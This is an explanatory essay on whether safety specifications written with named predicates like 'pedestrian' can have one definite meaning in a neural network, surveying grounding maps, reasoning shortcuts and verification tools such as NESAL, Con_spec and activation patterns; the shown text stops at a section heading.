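# Can a safety specification written in named predicates have a determinate interpretation in a neural network?

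## What gives a named predicate its meaning in a specification?

A safety specification is a set of formulas that people require a system to satisfy. For a self-driving car, one formula might be "whenever there is a pedestrian, the car stops". Formal verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that a system satisfies its specification in every case the formulas cover, whereas testing only samples those cases. A proof needs every word in the specification to have an exact meaning. Words like "and", "if" and "every" have had exact meanings in logic for over a century, but "pedestrian" has none. Giving it one is harder when the system contains a neural network, because a network is a very large collection of numbers, none of which is labelled "pedestrian".

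Whether a safety specification written in named predicates can have one definite interpretation in a neural network depends on what could connect the predicates to the numbers inside the network. Logic has precise terms for describing the predicates' side of that connection.

### Symbols and interpretations

First-order logic, the standard formal language for describing things and their properties, has two kinds of symbols. Logical symbols keep the same meaning everywhere: ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ¬ ("not"), → ("if … then"), ↔ ("exactly when"), ∀ ("for every"). Non-logical symbols have no meaning of their own. The important ones here are predicate symbols, such as `pedestrian(x)`. A specification's signature lists its non-logical symbols and the number of arguments each one takes.

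An interpretation gives the predicates in a specification their meaning. It consists only of a domain, which is the set of things the variables range over, and an extension for each predicate symbol, which is the set of things in the domain that the predicate is true of. For a two-place predicate like `closer_than(x, y)`, the extension is a set of pairs. An interpretation doesn't include a definition or picture of a pedestrian, and the spelling of the symbol doesn't restrict its extension. An interpretation can assign `pedestrian` the set of all red lights, or the empty set, without breaking any rule of logic.

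Once the extensions are fixed, mechanical rules determine whether a formula is true. `pedestrian(a)` is true when a belongs to the extension of `pedestrian`. A formula joined by ∧ is true when both halves are, and a formula that starts with ∀x is true when the rest holds for each member of the domain. Without an interpretation, a formula containing predicate symbols is in general neither true nor false.

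The choice of domain alone can change whether a formula is true. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case from a benchmark for AI systems that translate informal mathematics into formal statements. The input was a deliberately wrong step, which inferred 3^(x+2) = 51 from 3^x = 5, when the correct value is 45. The system's translation made x a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the "if" part never holds, the conditional is true of every x in the domain, and a proof checker will accept it. The same formula is false over the real numbers.

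### Four scenes

A small driving example is enough to show most of the problem. It comes from Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an overview of systems that combine neural networks with logical rules. A network receives dashcam images and the car must stop or go. The signature has three one-place predicates, `pedestrian`, `red_light` and `stop`, and the specification is a single rule:

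∀x ( stop(x) ↔ ( pedestrian(x) ∨ red_light(x) ) )

Let the domain be four images, one for each combination of the two concepts, and give the predicates the extensions any driver would expect.

| Scene | pedestrian | red_light | pedestrian ∨ red_light | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: empty road, green light | false | false | false | false |
| b: empty road, red light | false | true | true | true |
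| c: someone crossing, green light | true | false | true | true |
| d: someone crossing, red light | true | true | true | true |

So `pedestrian` has the extension {c, d}, `red_light` has {b, d} and `stop` has {b, c, d}. The last two columns agree in every row, which makes the rule true. If the car drove on in scene c, the extension of `stop` would shrink to {b, d} and the rule would be false, with c as the counterexample.

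If we exchange the two concepts, so that `pedestrian` has {b, d} and `red_light` has {c, d}, the fourth column does not change and the rule is still true. It also stays true if `red_light` covers all of {b, c, d} and `pedestrian` covers nothing. With `stop` fixed at {b, c, d}, neither concept may hold in scene a, and at least one must hold in each of the other three scenes, which can happen in three ways per scene. That leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 acceptable pairs of extensions out of a possible 256. One of the 27 is the intended interpretation, but a network that learns only from correct stop-or-go decisions can settle on a different one. Marconato and colleagues call this failure a reasoning shortcut.

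### From activations to extensions

*Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) repeats the standard definition of a feed-forward network as a function from n input numbers to m output numbers. The network alternates affine transformations (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) with a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Each stage is a layer, and the numbers a layer produces for a given image are its activations. A feature is a property of the input that the network computes and encodes in those activations. Researchers often take a feature to be a direction w in activation space, so that its strength for image x is the dot product w·h(x), where h(x) is the vector of activations.

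A feature is a function of the input and a predicate is a symbol, and nothing in either links it to the other. To give the predicate an extension in a network, someone has to add a grounding map, a function that computes the predicate's truth value or strength from the input or the activations.

Even the choice of cut-off in that map changes which images a predicate applies to. Marconato and colleagues describe an image for which the network outputs a probability of 0.9 for a red light, 0.2 for a pedestrian and 0.1 for a green light. A cut-off of 0.5 puts the image in the extension of `red_light` but not that of `pedestrian`, while a cut-off of 0.15 puts it in both. The network is the same in each case, and a cautious engineer could defend either cut-off.

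The outputs in that example have names because an engineer chose them in advance, but naming an output doesn't settle what it means. In a trained network, the name is closer to a comment in the source code. It affects neither the weights, which are set by training, nor the function those weights determine. Marconato and colleagues suspect that people expect names and meanings to match because they do match by construction in logic programming, where the programmer writes the clauses that define a predicate.

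### Three extensions under one name

Even a perfectly behaved grounding map leaves open which set it ought to match. "Pedestrian" can pick out at least three.

One candidate for the meaning of `pedestrian` is the set of cases in which there really is a pedestrian. This may not be a set of images. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish the scene around a vehicle (the other cars, the pedestrians, the cyclists, the layout of the road) from the image that reaches the network, and they call the step from scene to image "rendering". Suppose a child stands behind a parked van. The scenes with and without the child may render to the same pixels. `pedestrian` then has a definite extension over scenes but not over images, and no network that receives only the image can recover it. Reading the predicate as "a pedestrian is visible in the image"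 avoids this problem, but the specification then no longer covers the child.

Another candidate is the set that human annotators would mark. Annotators follow conventions that serve a purpose. Suppose a team labels dashcam images to explain why the car stopped, and so marks only the pedestrians who made it stop. A network that reproduced these labels perfectly would have learned something like "pedestrian who explains the stop", and it would be correct according to the labels whenever it did not mark a person waiting at the kerb.

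A predicate's extension can also be the set that the network and its grounding map actually compute. Proofs about the system tend to be about this set. *RepV* (2025), a method for checking plans against rules, lists driving rules in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. One rule requires that whenever `pedestrian` holds, the vehicle publishes no velocity command at the next step. The propositions about what the vehicle sees correspond to software calls that report detections. Under this reading, the extension of `red light` is the set of moments when the call returns "yes", which includes false alarms and excludes missed lights. A proof that the car always acts as required when the call returns "yes" is useful, but it doesn't cover the lights that the detector misses.

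### Existence, uniqueness, correctness

People who ask whether a predicate "has a meaning" in a network may be asking about existence, uniqueness or correctness. Existence means that at least one grounding map meets the chosen constraints, such as agreement with the rules, with some labels or with a causal test. Uniqueness means that all the maps that meet the constraints yield the same extensions. Correctness means that the extension is the intended one.

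If `pedestrian` and `red_light` can be exchanged, an interpretation exists but is not unique. Labels on every image in a dataset would make the interpretation unique on those images, but if the annotators had marked only the pedestrians who explain a stop, it would still be wrong for anyone who cares about all the people near the road. A correct interpretation can also be one of 27 candidates, with nothing in the data to identify it.

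An interpretation is admissible if it satisfies every constraint imposed so far. A predicate is determinate when all admissible interpretations give it the same extension, and a specification is determinate when they all give it the same truth value. Both depend on the constraints, so more evidence can make an indeterminate predicate determinate. In the four-scene example, correct labels for both concepts in scenes b and c reduce the 27 candidates to 3, and labels for scene d reduce the 3 to 1.

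If the constraints contradict each other, no interpretation is admissible, and every predicate is vacuously determinate under the definition, just as 3^x = 5 provably led to 51. An admissible interpretation must therefore be shown to exist before determinacy means anything.

A specification can be determinate even when its predicates are not. For example, the formula "whenever `pedestrian`, `stop`" is true of the car that stops in b, c and d under all 27 candidates, because every candidate places the extension of `pedestrian` within {b, c, d}.

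Exchanging two concepts can become dangerous when they are reused in another system. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), an earlier treatment of the same driving example, moves them into an autonomous ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. Suppose the network has exchanged the concepts of pedestrian and red light. The ambulance ignores what it classifies as a red light and stops only for what it classifies as a pedestrian, so it stops in scenes b and d and drives on in a and c. The formula "whenever `pedestrian`, `stop`" is true of this ambulance under the exchanged interpretation but false under the intended one, because there is a person on the road in scene c. Both interpretations were consistent with all of the car's data. An engineer who assumed that the network's concepts matched their names could therefore produce a valid proof of the formula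 for a vehicle that drives at someone.

### Cheap proofs and a missing semantics

For a long time this worry was somewhat academic, because proofs about real systems took so much work that few people got as far as arguing over the predicates. That has changed for ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its language model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that historically took experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the project took a few weeks. The proofs establish that, in a model of a computer, test programs built from the libraries exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Around the same time,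 Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days, with AI agents helping to write a proof of about 1.6 million lines.

"Memory-safety error" is also a named predicate, but unlike "pedestrian" it has a formal semantics. The kernel proof rests on a public mathematical model of the RISC-V processor design, which defines what each instruction does to the state of the machine. The domain is a set of machine states, and one can calculate whether a given state belongs to the extension of "invalid memory access". The model can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in it, along with 11 in the kernel, but they could find and fix the model's bug because the definition was written down.

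Software verification also has an interpretation problem. Tolmach and Klaus point out that a checked proof establishes that a theorem follows from certain definitions and axioms. It doesn't establish that the formal model matches the code, or that the theorem captures what anyone wanted. They cite a benchmark in which specifications written by frontier language models scored near 100% on syntax but around 46% on conformance to the actual code. There is a known way to make the model match the code, which is to derive the model mechanically from a defined semantics of the programming language. The same method can't be used for `pedestrian`, because nobody has defined a semantics of street scenes from which to derive it.

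Much of neural network verification doesn't use named predicates. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, a specification for a network N consists of a condition Φ on the input and a condition Ψ on the output, and the verifier must decide whether Ψ(N(x)) holds for every x that satisfies Φ. A typical example is local robustness, which requires every image within a small distance of a given image to get the same label. That distance is calculated from pixel values, so it is exact which images the condition covers, but the condition is very different from what a safety engineer wants to express. Even "realistic image" can't be specified this way, since, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains, the set of realistic images usually has no precise mathematical definition. Specifications commonly use small regions around the training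 images instead, and these may not include images of a pedestrian who resembles nobody in the training set.

Seshia and colleagues consider it "very hard, if not impossible" to write a formal specification for a task that mimics human perception. They advise specifying the whole vehicle instead, by requiring that its distance to every object around it exceed some minimum whenever it is moving. This is a real improvement for engineered systems because distance has a physical definition. But a proof that the vehicle meets this requirement needs a model of the environment that feeds images to the network, and whoever builds that model has to decide which scenes contain a pedestrian and what pedestrians look like. The model now depends on the undefined predicate that was removed from the specification. The underlying reason, as Marconato and colleagues note, is that concepts like these are complex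 functions of the input that nobody can, in practice, specify by hand. Engineers train networks to detect pedestrians for the same reason.

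## How do existing verification tools attach predicates to a network?

Existing tools attach a predicate to a network by supplying a grounding map along with the formula. In the proof, the predicate means whatever the map computes. The tools differ mainly in where they get the map.

### Inputs that are already measurements

Predicates are easy to attach to a network whose inputs are physical quantities. *Vehicle*, by Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, verifies a small network that keeps a car on a straight road in a cross-wind. The network receives two sensor readings, and one condition in the specification is that each reading lies within 3.25 metres of the centre of the road. The network expects inputs between 0 and 1, so the engineer writes a function that maps −4 metres to 0 and +4 metres to 1. The Vehicle compiler then turns the condition into 0.09375 ≤ x ≤ 0.90625 for each input x, where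 the lower bound is (4 − 3.25) / 8.

Daggitt and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the missing link between proofs about metres and proofs about unitless network inputs. Vehicle can close the gap here because somebody can write down the function that converts metres into network inputs. For a camera, the function would have to turn street scenes into pixels, and nobody has written such a function.

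Neural network verifiers share a query format called VNN-LIB. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) report in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that version 1.0 relied on network files whose semantics was informal and kept changing, and that it had no precise syntax, semantics or type system of its own. Version 2.0 supplies all three, so a query about numbers now has a definite meaning, but a query about pedestrians still needs a grounding map, which the format doesn't provide.

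### A second network in place of the predicate

One way to get the map is to train it. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from a network f that steers a car and a requirement that f slow down whenever a stop sign appears in front. Nobody can list every position, shape and angle of a stop sign in pixels. So they train a second network, g, to detect stop signs, and put it into the formula:

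if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate

They call g a specification network and their language NESAL (Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language). A NESAL property consists of a condition on the inputs, a list of networks to run on those inputs, and a condition on the results. It contains no quantifiers, and the verifier has to show that it holds for all real values of its variables.

The tool translates both networks into one formula. Each neuron gets a real variable, and a constraint sets that variable equal to the activation function applied to the weighted sum of the previous layer's variables. For a neuron that replaces negative sums with zero, the constraint is "if the sum Y is at most 0 then X = 0, and otherwise X = Y". The tool adds the negation of the property, g(x) = yes and f(x) ≠ decelerate, and uses a solver to search for numbers that satisfy the whole formula. If none exist, the property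 is proved, and if some do, they include the pixel values of a counterexample.

The solver treats the network under test, f, and the specification network, g, alike. A counterexample is an image on which the two disagree, and either may be wrong. A proof establishes that f brakes on every image for which g outputs "yes". If snow covers a stop sign and both networks miss it, the formula is still true of that image. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data, and preferably with a different architecture, to make such shared mistakes less likely. They also suggest that regulators or certification bodies could publish reference networks. An official g would settle which extension counts for certification, but a car that missed exactly the same signs as the official network would still pass.

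The variable x ranges over every possible grid of pixels, and most grids are noise. When Xie and colleagues checked an unrestricted property of this kind on handwritten digits, they found no counterexample that looked like a digit. They therefore added an autoencoder, another network that learns to reproduce the images in its training set and does badly on anything else. They then applied the property only where the reproduction error was small, and the counterexamples became much more digit-like. The autoencoder is a trained grounding map for "realistic image", so the proof now depends on two predicates whose extensions come from training.

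In 2022, Xie and colleagues experimented with very small networks, typically with three hidden layers of 10 to 35 neurons. Across 2,200 verification tasks on digits and German traffic signs, the digit networks failed every property, apart from one task that ran out of time. The traffic-sign networks all satisfied the simplest property, "if g detects class c, then f outputs c", and failed the others. The researchers attribute this success to the images' low resolution of 16 by 16 pixels. A property of this form also holds if g never outputs "yes", so a proof should come with at least one image for which g does.

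Specialised solvers have since scaled to networks with up to millions of neurons, according to Daggitt and colleagues. Larger networks make better detectors possible, but the formula is still about agreement between two networks.

### Con_spec: syntax and semantics

A specification network has its own activations, so a NESAL proof says nothing about whether f itself encodes stop signs. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, read the concepts from the network under test instead. Their language, Con_spec, has a short grammar:

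E ::= >(x, con₁, con₂) | predict(x, c) | ¬E | E ∧ E | E ∨ E

The variable x stands for an image, con₁ and con₂ are concept names such as `wheels` and `wings`, and c is an output class such as `truck`. The first kind of formula is a strength predicate, usually shortened to con₁ > con₂, and its intended reading is that con₁ is more strongly present in the image than con₂. A typical specification is

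predict(truck) → wheels > wings

If the classifier satisfies this, it outputs "truck" only when wheels are more evident than wings, which is at least a sensible reason for that label.

The language handles comparisons between concepts better than it handles whether a concept is present. It defines hasCon(x, con), "x contains con", to be true when con is stronger than every other concept on the list. Taken literally, this means no image can contain two concepts, because hasCon(x, wheels) requires wheels > metallic, while hasCon(x, metallic) requires metallic > wheels. One of Mangal and colleagues' examples requires that an image with metallic and wheels but without ears be classified as a truck or a car. Every classifier satisfies this requirement under the literal definition, because no image meets the condition. In practice, they compare a concept only with concepts that are irrelevant to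 the image. This fixes the definition, but someone must then know which concepts are irrelevant to an image before the predicate has an extension.

A Con_spec formula gets a truth value relative to a classifier f, an input v and a concept representation map, rep. The map assigns each concept name a function from images to real numbers. Then:

- con₁ > con₂ is true when rep(con₁)(v) > rep(con₂)(v);
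- predict(c) is true when c is the single highest-scoring class in f(v);
- ¬, ∧ and ∨ work as usual.

A classifier satisfies a specification with respect to rep and a set of inputs B when the specification is true for every v in B. The semantics accepts any rep of the right type, so Con_spec explicitly leaves the interpretation to the user.

### From captions to a hyperplane

Mangal and colleagues fill the slot with CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with captions. Its image encoder and text encoder both output vectors in the same 512-dimensional space. Training pushes the vectors of an image and its caption to point in the same direction.

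To get a direction for `metallic` without labeling any images with concepts, the method inserts the word into dozens of templates, from "a photo containing a … object" to "a doodle of a …", runs the results through the text encoder and averages the vectors to get q_metallic. The strength of `metallic` in an image is the cosine similarity between q_metallic and the image's CLIP vector.

This gives concept strengths in CLIP's embedding space, but the network under test is a separate classifier, ResNet18. Its encoder turns an image into a vector w of 512 activations, and its head, a single linear layer, turns w into ten class scores. To connect the two spaces, Mangal and colleagues fit an affine map, z = Mw + d, choosing M and d to minimise the average squared distance between Mw + d and CLIP's vector for the same training image. The strength of `metallic` for ResNet18 is then the cosine of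 the angle between Mw + d and q_metallic.

Suppose we want to prove predict(truck) → wheels > wings. The solver looks for a counterexample, a vector w with these properties:

1. each activation wᵢ lies between a lower bound lᵢ and an upper bound uᵢ;
2. the head's score for `truck` is at least as high as its score for every other class;
3. cos(Mw + d, q_wings) > cos(Mw + d, q_wheels).

The first two conditions are linear in w. The third has a cosine in it, which would normally make it much harder to solve. But both sides divide by the length of Mw + d, and that length cancels. Writing u for q_wings/‖q_wings‖ − q_wheels/‖q_wheels‖, the condition becomes (Mw + d)·u > 0, or

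w·(Mᵀu) + d·u > 0

The solver represents "wings more than wheels" as one side of a hyperplane in ResNet18's activation space, and takes at most a few seconds per specification.

Mangal and colleagues prove that verification can leave out the encoder, which is most of the network. Both the predicted class and the concept strengths depend on the image only through the activation vector w, so a specification holds for a set of images exactly when it holds for the set of activation vectors those images produce.

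### The case study

The case study uses RIVAL10, a dataset of about 26,000 images in ten classes. People have labelled each image for 18 attributes, which serve as the concepts. Mangal and colleagues count a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images have it. Trucks have six relevant concepts (wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text) and 12 irrelevant ones. Pairing each relevant concept with each irrelevant one gives 6 × 12 = 72 strength predicates for trucks, and the ten classes together have 522.

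ResNet18 classifies 96.73% of the test images correctly. The affine map accounts for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's vectors (R² = 0.786). Most of the strength predicates shown for trucks and cars hold on a high share of the test images; the exceptions are the predicates that involve `text`.

The proofs were less successful. The solver needs bounds on the activations, which together define a box. Mangal and colleagues took these bounds from real images, using the smallest and largest value of each activation among images the classifier labels as trucks, those it correctly labels as trucks, or smaller groups that share a pattern of neuron activity. They tried to prove only specifications whose strength predicate held on over 95% of training images. Violations shrank as the boxes did, but specifications held only in small regions. Two of the 11 smallest truck boxes satisfied every specification,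 and each of those two contained a single activation vector. In a separate experiment on CLIP itself, the solver found counterexamples to all 37 truck specifications and all 32 car specifications.

These failures are hard to interpret because the counterexample may lie in one of the many corners of the 512-dimensional box that no photograph would reach. Mangal and colleagues often explain the failures this way. A successful proof doesn't have this problem, because a property proved for the whole box holds for every image whose activations fall inside it.

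### What a Con_spec proof establishes

A proof of predict(truck) → wheels > wings shows that, for every vector w in the box, if the head gives `truck` the highest score, then Mw + d makes a smaller angle with the average vector of the "wheels" captions than with that of the "wings" captions. Drawing a conclusion about actual wheels requires an assumption about rep. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs are sound only relative to the meaning that rep gives each predicate.

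Two of the paper's test images show that this choice can change a formula's truth value. One is a photograph of a plane, which CLIP classifies correctly but ResNet18 classifies as a ship. When ResNet18's activations are sent through the affine map, CLIP's classifier also labels the result a ship. The other image is a ship, which CLIP again classifies correctly, but both ResNet18's own output and the label for the mapped vector are frog. Con_spec allows classes to serve as concepts, so on the first image, plane > ship is true if rep uses CLIP's own vector and false if rep goes through the affine map, even though the names and caption vectors are the same in both cases.

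Which version is better depends on what the predicate is for. CLIP's own vector is the better guide to what is in the picture. The mapped vector follows ResNet18's mistake in both cases, as it should if the aim is to describe the state of ResNet18, although an inaccurate map could produce the same result by accident. (Whether a readable direction shows what a network represents at all is a problem for every method that reads concepts from activations.)

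Mangal and colleagues argue that rep needs statistical validation in any case, so one may as well validate the mapped version directly. They test whether the expected strength predicates hold on images of each class. This test is weaker than it looks, because a map could do well on it using only the class that ResNet18 predicts. Such a map would give strength 1 to the concepts relevant to that class and 0 to the rest. It would pass all the tests on every image that ResNet18 classifies correctly, which is 96.73% of them. It would also make predict(truck) → wheels > wings true of every image, with no need for small boxes. A truck photographed from above, with no wheels visible, would have `wheels` at full strength. The CLIP map is surely closer to the intended interpretation, but the class-level test can't distinguish the two maps. RIVAL10's attribute labels for individual images could distinguish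 them, but the validation procedure doesn't use those labels.

Later work has kept the concept vectors but mostly dropped the proofs. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025) turns strength predicates into statistics for locating faults and monitoring a network in operation. *Fighting AI with AI* (2025) proposes using the map to decide whether a misclassification arises in the encoder or the head. *CAFD* (2026) applies the same kind of alignment to fault detection, and *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) applies it to explanation. An imprecise grounding map does less harm in these uses because a person can look at the flagged image.

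### Breaking the rule or breaking the concept

Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, object to both designs. CLIP introduces linguistic ambiguity and can confuse terms for things that look alike, such as "circle" and "octagon". Con_spec also reads every concept from a single layer, although simple visual concepts may be clearest in early layers and fade later. A separate specification network, as in NESAL, has no connection to what the network under test has learned.

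Their alternative is to collect a small labelled set for each concept and train a linear classifier on the activations of a hidden layer, leaving the network's weights alone. Different concepts can use different layers. The outputs become one-place predicates in rules such as

red ∧ octagonal → stop_sign

The method searches for the smallest change to an image that makes the rule false, rather than proving the rule. Such an attack has to remove the output `stop_sign` while `red` and `octagonal` stay true, whereas an ordinary adversarial attack only has to remove `stop_sign`. The outputs that count as a success are therefore a subset of those for the ordinary attack. Dankworth and Schwalbe prove this subset relation and expect it to make the counterexamples more useful for retraining, but theirs is a position paper and the experiments are only planned.

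A counterexample to the rule can arise in two ways. The altered sign may still be a red octagon that the network no longer classifies as a stop sign, which is a real fault in the network. Or the alteration may have turned the sign grey while the concept classifier still outputs `red`, which is a fault in the grounding map. Dankworth and Schwalbe suspect that concepts are generally easier to attack than logic, because concept classifiers are noisy. If they are right, a search for the easiest counterexample will tend to find errors in the grounding map first. They also note that retraining the network on the results can destroy the concept outputs, which depend on activations that the retraining changes. The predicates would then need new extensions before anyone could check whether the rule holds.

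The method uses fuzzy logic, in which truth values run from 0 to 1. Ordinary logic fixes the meanings of "and" and "if … then", but fuzzy logic has three standard ways to compute them. If the outputs are 0.9 for `red`, 0.8 for `octagonal` and 0.3 for `stop_sign`, the three ways give the rule different values.

| Fuzzy logic | red ∧ octagonal | Value of the rule | True at a cut-off of 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
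| Gödel (minimum) | 0.80 | 0.30 | no |
| Product | 0.72 | 0.496 | no |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.70 | 0.60 | yes |

The calculation treats "if a then b" as "not a, or b". For the same image, network and concept classifiers, whether the rule is broken depends on how ∧ and → are defined.

### Specifications in English

*Talking with Verifiers* (Elboher, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets users write specifications in ordinary language, such as "The bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded." A language model extracts an object ("bird beak") and an operation ("occlude"). An object detector that accepts arbitrary descriptions then finds the beak in one photograph, x, and returns a rectangle. If the user rejects the rectangle, the system returns "unknown". If the user approves it, the system writes a query for an ordinary verifier to check whether N(x′) = N(x) for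 every image x′ made by masking the rectangle in x, where N is the network.

The language model identified objects and operations correctly in 85% to 100% of cases. The detector found the right region in 55% of cases at its best setting and 23% at its worst. It found the right region with at least one setting in 83% of cases, but a user would have to know which setting to trust in each case. On a table of credit applications, the success rate was 100%, because "age" is the name of a column.

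The query also replaces the sentence's "classified correctly" with N(x′) = N(x), which only requires the prediction to stay the same. No detector could fix this mismatch. The bird classifier in the experiments is about 75% accurate, and when it misidentifies a bird, the verifier can still return "safe" if the classifier gives the same wrong answer without the beak. Elboher and colleagues write that users can work in natural language "without sacrificing soundness or completeness". This is true of the verifier and the query it receives, but the proof does not involve the English sentence.

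The approval step may be the best idea in the pipeline. A person looks at the photograph and confirms that the rectangle contains the beak, so `beak` has its intended extension, or close to it, for that photograph. In one demonstration, the user asks about a "purple thorn in the bottom", the detector puts a box around a purple flower, and the query goes ahead with the region the user meant despite the wrong word. But the approval doesn't give `beak` an extension on any other photograph, and a specification for a car has to cover photographs that nobody has looked at yet.

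### Where the objects come from

Most of these languages can't express a relation between two things in the same picture. Con_spec has one variable, which stands for the whole image. NESAL allows several, but each stands for a network's complete input, so a formula can relate two images but not two people in the same image. The universal quantifier ("for every image in B") is outside the formula.

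This matters even for simple rules. Suppose a car has to stop when a pedestrian is on the road. With whole images as the domain, the natural attempt is `pedestrian(x) ∧ on_road(x)`, and it is true of a picture with a person on the pavement and a dog on the road. What the rule needs is a domain of objects:

∃o ( pedestrian(o) ∧ on_road(o) )

An engineer could define a single predicate `pedestrian_on_road(x)` for images and train a network for it. Each combination of object, place and relation would then need its own grounding map, and the engineer could no longer use logic to derive one from another.

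Earlier work on logic and networks quantified over other domains. *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding* (Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, 2021) lets "for every x" range over the images in a dataset. It reports a truth value of 0.98 over 3,000 images for the formula that every striped, horse-like animal is a zebra. The quantifier is a kind of average, so a few exceptions hardly lower the truth value, whereas in ordinary logic a single exception would make the formula false.

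In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) quantify over pixel positions. They express the rule that heads and limbs belong to a person as "if pixel p shows a body part, then there is a pixel q close to p that belongs to a person". A person detector's boxes supply the pixels for `person`, and small models attached to its hidden layers supply those for `arm`, `eye` and so on. `CloseBy` needs no training and is the only predicate in the rule whose extension anyone can calculate by hand, because it is a formula about the distance between pixels.

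However, the rule is about pixels rather than people. If the detector misses a pedestrian standing next to one it has found, the missed person's arm may be close enough to the other person's box to satisfy the rule. Schwalbe and colleagues use such rules to score networks and to raise alarms during operation, but don't prove that the rules hold for all inputs. During operation, the rules catch a substantial share of detection errors.

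To quantify over real objects, a tool has to run a detector first and use the detections as its domain. The detector then determines both the domain and the predicates' extensions. If it overlooks a child, the child is missing from the domain rather than misclassified as a non-pedestrian, so better labels for `pedestrian` wouldn't help. The specification "for every pedestrian, the car keeps its distance" can then be true even if the car is too close to the child, and it is automatically true if the detector returns nothing. Proving something about the missed child would require a bound on the detector's errors, which these tools don't provide.

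### Patterns without names

One response to these problems is to avoid named predicates. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2023) writes specifications in terms of the network's own neurons. It calls a neuron active if its output is positive. A neural activation pattern is a pair of sets, the neurons that must be active and the neurons that must be inactive. All other neurons can be active or inactive.

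The pattern for the digit 1 comes from running every training image of a 1 through the network and counting how many activate each neuron. With a threshold δ of 0.99, a neuron joins the first set if at least 99% of the images activate it and the second set if at most 1% do. Lowering δ adds more neurons to the sets, so the pattern becomes stricter and fewer images follow it.

| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
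|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, Geng and colleagues proved that the network labels every input that follows the pattern as 1. The pattern covers 84% of the test images of a 1, while the usual specification, a small region around each training image, covers none. For example, one test image differs from its nearest training image by 0.53 at the pixel where they differ most. A region around that training image large enough to include the test image would also include an input the network labels 8, because a change of 0.2 per pixel is enough to produce that label. The researchers also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits, but this fails for every pair at δ = 1.

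These proofs need no grounding map, because "neuron 17 is active" has an exact extension in the network. Patterns are probably the most determinate predicates in this area, but nobody knows what a pattern means. Geng and colleagues suggest that theirs is, to some extent, a reasonable machine-checkable definition of the digit 1 in this dataset. This reintroduces the name, which a person now attaches after looking at which images follow the pattern. They also show a test image that follows the verified pattern for 1 but is officially labelled 7. They attribute the mismatch to the label, and point out that images like this one look alike to people too.

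They may well be right about that image, but the proof can't show whether they are. It establishes that inputs which follow the pattern get the output 1, whether or not they look like a 1. With handwritten digits, a person can judge by looking at the images. If a pattern were mined from a driving network's responses to pedestrians, the same question would arise for every street scene that produces the pattern, including scenes nobody has photographed.

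## Can the specification's own axioms fix what its predicates refer to?

All but one of the tools above get a predicate's extension from outside the formula, whether from a measurement, a trained network, captions or a person looking at a picture. The exception, the activation pattern, has an exact extension but no name. Letting the formulas themselves fix the extension would be more convenient, and mathematicians have long introduced terms this way. Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry* (1899) leaves points and lines undefined and gives axioms relating them. Any objects that satisfy the axioms can serve as the points and lines. Perhaps a specification with enough rules about pedestrians, traffic lights and braking would leave only one thing that `pedestrian` could mean.

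It would not, and the proof is short.

### Moving the scenes around

Any interpretation can be turned into a second one using a bijection π from its domain to itself, which is a function under which every member is the image of exactly one member. The second interpretation applies π to the extension of each predicate. The new extension of `pedestrian` contains π(x) for each x in the old one, and the new extension of `closer_than` contains (π(x), π(y)) for each pair (x, y) in the old one. Every sentence has the same truth value under both interpretations.

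The proof starts with the smallest formulas. We chose the new extension of `pedestrian` so that the predicate is true of π(x) under the new interpretation exactly when it is true of x under the old one. The same equivalence holds for formulas built with ¬, ∧ or ∨ because it holds for their parts. It holds for formulas that start with ∀x because every member of the domain is π(x) for some x, so checking every π(x) is the same as checking every x. A complete sentence has no free variables, so its truth value is the same under both interpretations.

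Of the four driving scenes, a is an empty road with a green light, b has only a red light, c has only a pedestrian and d has both. Let π exchange b and c. The pedestrian and red-light concepts then swap their extensions, {c, d} and {b, d}, while `stop` remains {b, c, d}. This is the exchange that made the ambulance drive at someone. By the permutation argument, it preserves the truth of every sentence in these three predicates, not just the rule about stopping, so adding more such rules can't exclude it.

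If π exchanges a and b instead, the extension of `stop` becomes {a, c, d}. The rule is still true, but anyone watching the car can see that it doesn't stop in scene a. Only six of the 24 permutations of the four scenes leave the extension of `stop` unchanged.

### From 256 to 27, and from 27 to 6

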